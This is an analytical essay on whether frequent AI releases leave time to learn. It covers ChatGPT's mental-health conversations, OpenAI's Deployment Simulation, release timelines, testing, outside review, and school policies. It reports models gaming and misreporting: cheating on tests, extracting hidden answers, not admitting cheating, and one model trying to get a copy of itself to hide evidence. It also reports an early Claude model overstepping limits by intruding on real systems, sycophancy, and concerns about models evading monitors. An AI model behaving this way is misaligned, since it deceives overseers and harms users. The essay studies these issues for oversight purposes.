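In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how common such conversations were. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of weekly users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent and that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by then, so these percentages come to about 560,000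 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

The figures count people who showed signs of distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Some would have been just as ill without it, and it may have helped others. Measuring its effect would require comparing them with similar people who used the chatbot differently or not at all. The counts are also uncertain because the conditions are rare. If one person in 10,000 has a condition, a test that catches every case but wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000 would flag about 1,100 people in a million, only 100 of whom have the condition.

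OpenAI retrained the model using what it had learned, with help from more than 170 clinicians. It estimated that answers falling short of its standards were 65% to 80% less common in real use with the October version of GPT-5 than with the August version. On a new set of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations, the October version met the standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o found that it gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

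OpenAI was still under the commercial pressure that had helped get the April update released. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that same month that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and pointed them to a goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year.

The courts have established very little so far. On 3 February 2026, California combined several suits into a single coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. In August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side. Tech Justice Law, a non-profit that represents some of the families, announced three more suits on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old boy. No reported verdict has yet tested the allegations in these complaints. A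 trial could reveal records of what OpenAI's staff knew before each launch, which would settle more than either post-mortem has.

The plaintiffs' lawyers also criticize the release strategy. On its page about another of the cases, Tech Justice Law accuses OpenAI of "releasing powerful AI products to the public and learning from what happens", and calls the death in that case a foreseeable result. If the harm was foreseeable, OpenAI did not need public use to discover it.

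### How many users it takes to find such a fault

This harm was known to be possible before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's language model, and some of its users became deeply attached to their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Sycophancy was also a known risk. A researcher had described it in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

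A far smaller release could probably also have revealed distressed users. If a share *p* of users shows some sign in a given week, a trial needs roughly 3/*p* users for a 95% chance of including at least one case. Signs of possible psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of users in a week, so a trial would need about 4,300 people to detect them. A trial with 100,000 people who resembled ChatGPT's ordinary users would include about 70 such cases in a week, and about 150 people with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Anyone reading those conversations would have learned that the model needed to handle them well.

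Finding out whether the chatbot leaves people worse off takes longer and requires a comparison, but it doesn't require a mass audience. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 recruits who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This result alone doesn't show whether heavy use caused those outcomes or people who were already struggling used ChatGPT more, but it was a reason to be wary of an update that brought people back more often.

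Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments that come closer to isolating the cause. People who used a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right, less likely to say they should apologise or change their behaviour, and more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. This helps explain how OpenAI's A/B test went wrong. The test had real users, but the company was treating a possible symptom of the problem as a sign of success, so even ten times as many users would not have given a better answer.

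Some of what OpenAI learned would have been harder to learn on a small scale. It wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A trial in 2023 would have underestimated this, because the habit grew as people became familiar with the product. Conversations that last for months are also hard to reproduce with paid volunteers.

Having a test for a fault does not guarantee that the fault is gone. Several years after Anthropic built its sycophancy test, it studied real requests to Claude for personal guidance. The study, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, which were exceptions to the general pattern. Anthropic already knew from laboratory testing that models flatter people, but it learned from real conversations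 where Claude still did so most.

So the GPT-4o episode supports a narrower claim than OpenAI's. Real users did reveal problems that the company's tests had missed, but a few thousand to a hundred thousand users, monitored for some months by people looking for the right signs, would probably have revealed most of them. The main effects of releasing the model to hundreds of millions more were publicity, which made the company act faster, and wider exposure to the fault.

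### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI has since developed a method that could replace some of this learning. It announced Deployment Simulation on 16 June 2026 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the full account. The idea is to find out how an unreleased model would have answered people who were talking to its predecessor:

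1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Another model grades every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model.
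5. If OpenAI releases the model, researchers grade real conversations in the same way and check the forecast.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They measured error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. The median error was 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 10 bad replies in 100,000 when the true figure is 15, but some errors were far larger. The figures below, for GPT-5.4, include two of the better forecasts and three of the poorer ones.

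| Bad replies per 100,000 | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had looked something up. It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations with these models. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found afterwards that their audit would have caught it before release. But for GPT-5.4, they underestimated by a factor of 21 how often users would encounter it.

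Deployment Simulation did best where behaviour changed most. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where it could be compared with OpenAI's existing tests, which were built from prompts that had caused trouble before, it was right in 12 of 13 cases and the tests were right in 7. But many rates hardly changed between models, and assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall. Deployment Simulation was closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score.

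OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as "pre-registered", but the researchers filed only the first set, on 6 March 2026, before the release. They later improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results, which protects against adjusting a forecast to fit the answer. On the March forecasts, the method's advantage over the existing tests was small enough to be due to chance. Williams and colleagues disclose all this, along with later corrections that made their method look worse.

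Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When GPT-5.2 was asked to tell real conversations from tests, it labelled about 5% of both the real and the replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the material from conventional tests.

Williams and colleagues also tried the method on coding agents, which are harder to simulate because they edit files and contact other systems. Running an unreleased agent on those systems could cause the damage that the researchers want to predict, so they had another model imitate the tools' responses. They used 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. When the imitating model had access to the code and records of earlier tool responses, a model asked to tell the real record from the simulated one was right only about half the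 time. A company could therefore check for some dangers before it lets its own staff use a model.

### What the simulation cannot see

Rare failures are the clearest example of what testing misses. OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing it, but a popular chatbot would produce it repeatedly. Even one occurrence could be unacceptable if the failure were helping someone build a weapon. OpenAI still relies on red teaming and other targeted tests for such dangers.

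The simulation also covers only a single reply from the new model. The conversation before it may be long, but the older model wrote the chatbot's side. The researchers would therefore miss it if the new model gradually drew a lonely person into dependence over several weeks. This might be one reason the forecast for emotional reliance was three times too low, although Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments.

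Replaying conversations also works only if the graders recognise bad behaviour. To detect deception, they often check the model's written reasoning for signs of intent. If future models reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions, replaying more conversations will not make deception easier to detect.

Deployment Simulation would probably have detected GPT-4o's flattery, which was common and visible in single replies, but only if someone had decided to count it. Even the 2026 paper's 20 categories don't include a separate one for sycophancy, though two cover the related problems of delusional beliefs and emotional reliance. OpenAI would then have had to trust the count over its test users' enthusiasm, when it had already overruled its own experts.

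Used well, the method leaves OpenAI with less to learn by exposing people to a new model. In the economic models' terms, it raises the chance that tests will find a harm without a release. But the conversations it replays come from earlier releases. A company with no public product, such as SSI, has none to replay, and OpenAI notes that outside evaluators usually can't get such conversations because they are private.

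Public data can fill part of the gap, even when it consists of old conversations with a much weaker model than the one being studied. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a set of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. With 100,000 of these conversations, their average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

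The method requires people to keep using some model, but it does not require frequent releases of new ones. If OpenAI released nothing for a year, people would still talk to the existing model, and the company would have fresh conversations to replay. The method would face a harder test when OpenAI released a much stronger system, because people would ask it to do things they had never thought of asking its predecessor. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, from four fairly similar models, do not show that the method would still work after such a jump.

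## Whether the time between releases was long enough to learn

A fault found in public use can improve the next model only if someone studies it and acts on it in time. In 2023, OpenAI promised to keep a tight loop of release, learning and correction. Its launch dates show how much time it has had for each round.

### OpenAI's releases since GPT-3

The table lists the general-purpose models that OpenAI presented at launch as its strongest or among its strongest, and leaves out cheaper and specialised versions. It ends with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as a frontier model for the hardest projects. A release counts as a new generation if it was the first in the GPT series with a new whole number. Dates are for the public launch, except for GPT-3, where the date is the start of its private test.

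| Model | Launch | Days since the row above | New generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | | Yes |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 30 November 2022 | 902 | |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 104 | After 33 months |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 237 | |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 189 | |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 122 | |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 168 | |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 48 | |
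| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 | After 29 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 | |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 210, with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in between | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 | After 13 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 | |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI launched one of these models every 146 days on average. Since GPT-5, the average has been 67 days, counting GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra probably marked the onset of AGI. OpenAI launched a successor 11 weeks later. That gap was longer than OpenAI had planned, because it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) compared the November model directly with GPT-6 Astra.

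Counting generations by model name is crude, because companies choose names partly to sell their models. The o1 model, which worked through a problem at length before answering, was arguably as big a change as a model with a new whole number in its name. Counting it as a generation would split the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 into gaps of 18 and 11 months. On either count, new generations used to be years apart and now come about once a year.

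Anthropic and Google have kept a similar pace. Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024 and Claude 4 in May 2025. Google launched Gemini 1 in December 2023, Gemini 2 a year later and Gemini 3 in November 2025. Smaller updates come much closer together. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 after two and a half months.

Outside testers have to keep up with every company at once. GPT-5.1 came out on 12 November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Testers who wanted to study each model before the next came out had six days for GPT-5.1, six for Gemini 3 Pro and 17 for Claude Opus 4.5.

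The time for learning can also be shorter than the time between launches, because a developer starts work on a model long before releasing it. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. How people used ChatGPT could still influence GPT-4's filters and later safety training, but not its basic abilities.

### How long testing took

GPT-4 reached the public seven months after it finished training, and OpenAI said it had spent six months on safety work. Later models had much less time. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024) reported that the company squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet its launch date. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that some people testing o3 had only days. Some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities came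 to light only two months into testing, one of its testers told the newspaper, so a one-week test would have missed them.

METR, a non-profit that measures the capabilities and risks of AI models, made the same complaint publicly. It said it had relatively little time to test o3 and the smaller o4-mini compared with o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It expected that more effort would have drawn better results from the models. A hurried test of dangerous capabilities therefore tends to make a model look weaker than it is.

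OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety. It said that automated tests had made evaluation faster, and that the earlier versions, or checkpoints, it gave testers were essentially the same as the models it released. Both replies are partly convincing, because automated tests can try thousands of known dangerous requests on a new model overnight, and a checkpoint from shortly before launch may well behave like the final product.

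But automated tests mostly look for faults that people have already described, and late changes to a model can matter. When early reviewers complained that GPT-6.2 Astra got stuck in loops and stopped work too soon, OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If those changes were big enough to affect a reviewer's opinion, they could also have affected the results of a safety test. In the o3 experiment described earlier, honesty changed much more within one training run, though the checkpoints were further apart.

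Some kinds of learning can't be sped up much. The table shows how long several lessons took to learn, and two of its entries need explanation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems during a test. The model had been told it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

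| Lesson | Time it took |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Days to notice and reverse |
| Risks from agents inside four companies | Four weeks to assess, plus time to write up |
| Effects of daily ChatGPT use on 981 people | A month of use in autumn 2024, with results in March 2025 |
| Intrusion by the early Opus 4.6 | Seven months to discover, from January to August 2026 |
| Reward-seeking in o3 | 15 months from the model's launch to the published study |

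A gap of 67 days between releases is long enough for OpenAI to notice and correct a fault like GPT-4o's several times over. The month-long trial would also fit in that gap and leave about five weeks for analysis, but its results took months to appear. By the time the o3 study appeared, at least five of the later models in the launch table were already public.

A late lesson can still help with current models, but by then people had already used several later ones that developers built without it.

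### How much changes in three months, or in twelve

Models' capabilities change more in a three-month gap between releases when progress is faster. METR measures this progress with the time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days (6.4 months) from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

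If capability grows steadily and a developer always releases its latest model, the size of a step depends on the gap between releases and the doubling time:

growth per release = 2^(gap ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | 3-month gap | 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.4 times | 3.6 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 10 times |

Kinniment and colleagues found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set with checkable answers. At the current rate of growth, models released three months later would handle tasks of about 48 hours, and models released twelve months later would handle tasks of about 272 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. At the older rate, the twelve-month figure would be about 98 hours.

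If a developer released one model a year throughout, the step from each model to the next would therefore have grown from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 10. To keep the old step size, it would have to release a model every 6.7 months.

OpenAI has done roughly this, keeping its steps small, as its doctrine requires, by halving the time between releases. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it made a release every 146 days, which implies an average step of about 1.7 times on the long-run trend. It now makes one every 67 days, which implies about 1.5 times on the current trend. Progress had probably sped up before GPT-5, which would make the earlier steps larger.

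But releasing more often doesn't give people more time overall. They now have only 3.6 months to learn about each doubling, down from more than six.

Testing also takes longer as models get better. If 50 tasks take 32 hours each, timing two experts on every task requires 3,200 hours of skilled work, or eight weeks for ten people working full time. If tasks had to be ten times as long a year later, the same ten people would need more than a year and a half. Testers can use fewer tasks or estimate how long people would take, but their results are then less certain.

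There is good reason not to read the trend too literally. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Going from 27 hours to 272 could be harder or easier than either.

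The doubling time looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), it changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, though the horizons of individual models could be off by a factor of 2.3. If the 3.6-month estimate were off by 10%, horizons would grow between about 8 and 13 times in a year. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more capable people, which is a possible source of bias.

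A more serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's records of how AI performs on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

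AI models' main weakness seems to be judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on that work, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

Ordinary users may thus have had more time to get used to AI than the 3.6-month figure suggests. This does little to reassure people who worry about hacking, because models have improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result, and a computer can check whether an attack worked.

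### Cheating, from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating on tasks is a useful test of whether there was time to learn between releases, because several organisations have reported it in successive generations of models. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In April 2025, TechCrunch reported METR's concern about o3's tendency to manipulate tests in its own favour. GPT-5 came out four months later, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) again described many cases of cheating, which an AI monitor had found by reading the model's reasoning.

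Models were still cheating a year later. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models hacking exercises with set limits and ran each model 475 times. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. With that many runs, chance alone could produce a difference of about four percentage points between two models that cheat equally often, so the results show no clear improvement across the three OpenAI models.

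GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR could not measure its ability properly. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. At the current doubling rate, that difference equals about 16 months of progress, and OpenAI replaced the model after two months. METR didn't consider either number reliable, and relied partly on other benchmarks to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

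According to The Decoder, AISI concluded that cheating depends substantially on how a company trains a model, including its alignment training, and not just on the model's capability. Developers can therefore reduce it. OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September over the balance between persistence and unauthorised behaviour, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later. The order of events suggests that the extra time helped, but the low score could also be partly due to Gray Swan's choice of scenarios.

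A falling rate could also be a cause for concern. In June, METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because a company that catches obvious cheating might also catch worse things. It praised OpenAI for not training the model against its written reasoning, since such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

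Developers cannot reliably detect cheating by asking the model. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, but a developer that relied on their answers would greatly underestimate the problem.

### Whether safety assurance has kept pace

Outside reviews of Anthropic provide the best public evidence on whether developers can demonstrate the safety of their models as fast as they build them. In August 2026 the company published a risk report covering its models as of 15 July, including one slightly more capable than Mythos 5 that it used only internally. It judged the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment to be low.

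Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

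If models are safe mainly because they are weak, each improvement in capability removes some of that safety, whereas a strong safeguard could carry over to the next model. Safety that depends on weakness is a strong example for the critics who say that small steps teach little about stronger systems.

The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review appeared 97 days after the date the report covered. At the current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown about 1.8 times in that time, so the reviewers were judging models that were no longer at the frontier.

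A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), took longer and came out on 5 November. It agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If METR is right, a warning meant to give people time to prepare reached the public nearly four months late, or about one full doubling.

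Anthropic's previous report had received a worse review. The report argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. In the version published in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report after their exchange. Outside review therefore had some effect, three months after the report's date.

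None of this shows that the models were dangerous, and in July METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk. But the quality of the argument for that conclusion had fallen behind, and a company can keep reaching the right conclusion from a poor argument only while its models aren't capable of much harm.

### Putting assessors inside the company

One way to learn faster is to let outsiders start testing a model before it is finished. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish whether a model has merely learned to evade its monitors. Finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

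OpenAI gave METR part of that access in 2026. For the spring assessment of agents inside the four companies, each company let METR examine its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final version and another without its usual safeguards, answered a questionnaire, and shared reports of internal incidents. METR published its findings on 26 June, 13 days before the public launch. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says outside assessment adds protection against "self-confirmation", meaning a company's tendency to believe its own results.

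This was quick but not yet independent oversight, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. By informal agreement they checked only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal accountability.

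On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Such assessors could examine a model during training, without having to request each document or wait for a risk report.

There is already some evidence that outside access helps reveal faults. Anthropic's first search for intrusions covered about 141,000 test records and missed the one by the early Opus 4.6. Its staff found the missing records in August while collecting material to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

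Assessors still need to be able to share what they learn. METR used its new access to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Newsroom America reported an estimate that AI might be doubling the pace. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help competitors. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but other researchers could not check them, and other developers could not learn much from the details.

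Six assessors also can't read enough records themselves to keep up with the models. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million records for closer review, and the company used Claude to review them. If each of the six assessors read 200 records a day with no days off, they would need about 21 years to read them all. They will have to rely on AI for most of the reading, and they will need a way to check that the AI reports what it finds.

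## Whether institutions and users adapted between releases

Iterative deployment is supposed to help both developers and society learn from each release. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that gradual release would let society and AI "co-evolve". For that to happen, schools, lawmakers and cybersecurity professionals have to learn from one generation of models in time to prepare for the next.

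### What adaptation consists of

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who can get it. The paper describes a sequence in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Developers act on the first two steps when they release a model in stages or train it to refuse requests, while society adapts by acting on the later steps.

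Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a weapons maker's staff into giving away access to its files. The company can adapt in three ways:

- *Avoid.* It makes the attack harder to attempt, for instance by hiding its employees' contact details.
- *Defend.* It makes the attack less likely to succeed, by training staff to recognise such emails.
- *Remedy.* It limits the damage from a successful attack, by keeping misleading documents among the real ones.

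A society that adapts well repeatedly identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. This can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They recommend staged release because it gives the rest of society more time to adapt.

They also expect restrictions on models to become less effective as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

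This fall in cost limits how long defenders have to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Governments that tried to keep a dangerous capability from ever spreading would need increasingly invasive controls as the necessary hardware became more common. Toner would rather use the buffer to prepare for the capability's spread.

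Developers can give society more time to adapt by delaying wide access to a new capability, and researchers can do so by forecasting it sooner, so that work starts earlier. For example, if researchers use tests to predict a hacking skill three months before the first model has it, and freely available models acquire it nine months after that, defenders have a year to prepare.

Toner doubts that this would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. A new technique could also make models that are already widespread more dangerous overnight, leaving no time to adapt. She is much less confident that adaptation would protect against AI takeover, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

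A response counts as evidence for iterative deployment if a release prompted it, it arrived before the next generation of models, and it suited what that generation could do. The results differ for schools, European law and computer security.

### Schools

Schools had no time to prepare, because students could use ChatGPT on the day it launched. New York City's school district, the largest in the US, has since changed its AI policy about once per model generation, though at very uneven intervals.

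| Date | New York's policy on student use | OpenAI's latest series |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Restricts ChatGPT on school devices and networks | GPT-3.5 |
| May 2023 | Encourages schools to explore it | GPT-4 |
| March 2026 | Tells teachers to use caution | GPT-5 |
| September 2026 | Stops most use through eighth grade for a year | GPT-6, launched the next day |

New York City first responded to ChatGPT by blocking it in schools, about five weeks after its launch (Klein, 2023, *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools*). Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked it (Education Week, 2023).

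New York reversed course in May, two months after GPT-4's release. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, schools chancellor Banks wrote that the restriction had never been a complete ban, since schools could request access as they did for YouTube. He thought "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked the technology's potential, and promised teachers a toolkit and examples of good use. The block was clearly a response to ChatGPT and came before GPT-4, but it did little to prepare schools for a better chatbot that students could use at home.

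AI use in schools then grew faster than policy, training and guidance. Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025) describes surveys by the research organisation RAND of more than 16,000 students, parents and educators in the 2024–25 school year. They found that 54% of students used AI for schoolwork, over 15 percentage points more than in a separate survey a year earlier. Among teachers of English, mathematics and science, 53% used it to plan or teach, up more than 25 points. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, Education Week (2026) reported a survey in which 58% of teachers had received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback, and 69% had received none on using it for tutoring.

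New York City's March 2026 rules for AI in public schools sorted uses by traffic-light colors. They barred staff from using AI to decide grades or discipline (red), allowed it for lesson planning (green), and classed student use as yellow. Critics found this vague, and thousands of parents petitioned for a moratorium, according to Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*.

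The city announced one on 2 September. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) says it covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of enrolment, with exceptions for disabled students and those learning English, among others. Up to 50,000 high school students can join supervised pilots of five tools, one of them limited to 15 minutes a week. A group of students, parents, teachers and experts will then recommend what to do in later years.

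The same week, Los Angeles blocked generative AI on school devices for an estimated 378,000 students. Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* reported that the decision surprised members of the school board, which had just set up a committee to develop a policy. In Chicago, school board candidates were signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

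These restrictions grew out of parents' worries about technology in schools, which had built up over several years, and no particular model prompted them. Findings about models did enter the debate in one case, when Jo Anne Simon, a member of the New York State Assembly, supported the city's policy by citing a METR report on OpenAI. She took the report as proof that models learn to lie, cheat and cover their tracks.

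The restrictions also fit current products poorly. Google Search now summarises results with generative AI by default, and many design and translation tools have generative AI built in. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, that turning it off for a whole school may be impossible. Los Angeles asked students not to interact with the search summaries, but students can hardly avoid reading them. The Los Angeles filter also doesn't cover a student's own phone or laptop unless the student signs in with a school account.

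Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, said the fact that AI is everywhere is "a lazy argument" for giving up on a ban. She thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products. This is plausible for companies that sell to schools, since two districts with about a million affected students between them are valuable customers. It is less plausible for general chatbots, which students can use without a school's permission.

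In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said educators should "set the pace for how AI is adopted in schools". Schools can decide how quickly to bring AI into lessons, but they don't control how quickly the technology changes. At its recent pace, OpenAI would launch about four frontier models during New York's school year, so the models behind the tools in the city's pilots may change before the pilots end.

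### What researchers found out about learning

Schools that wanted to base their policies on evidence had little of it. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, drew on a collection of 1,686 papers. Only 52 gave strong evidence of cause and effect, up from 20 in a review eight months earlier. Five of the 28 new studies of tools for students took place in US schools, and most of the others involved university students.

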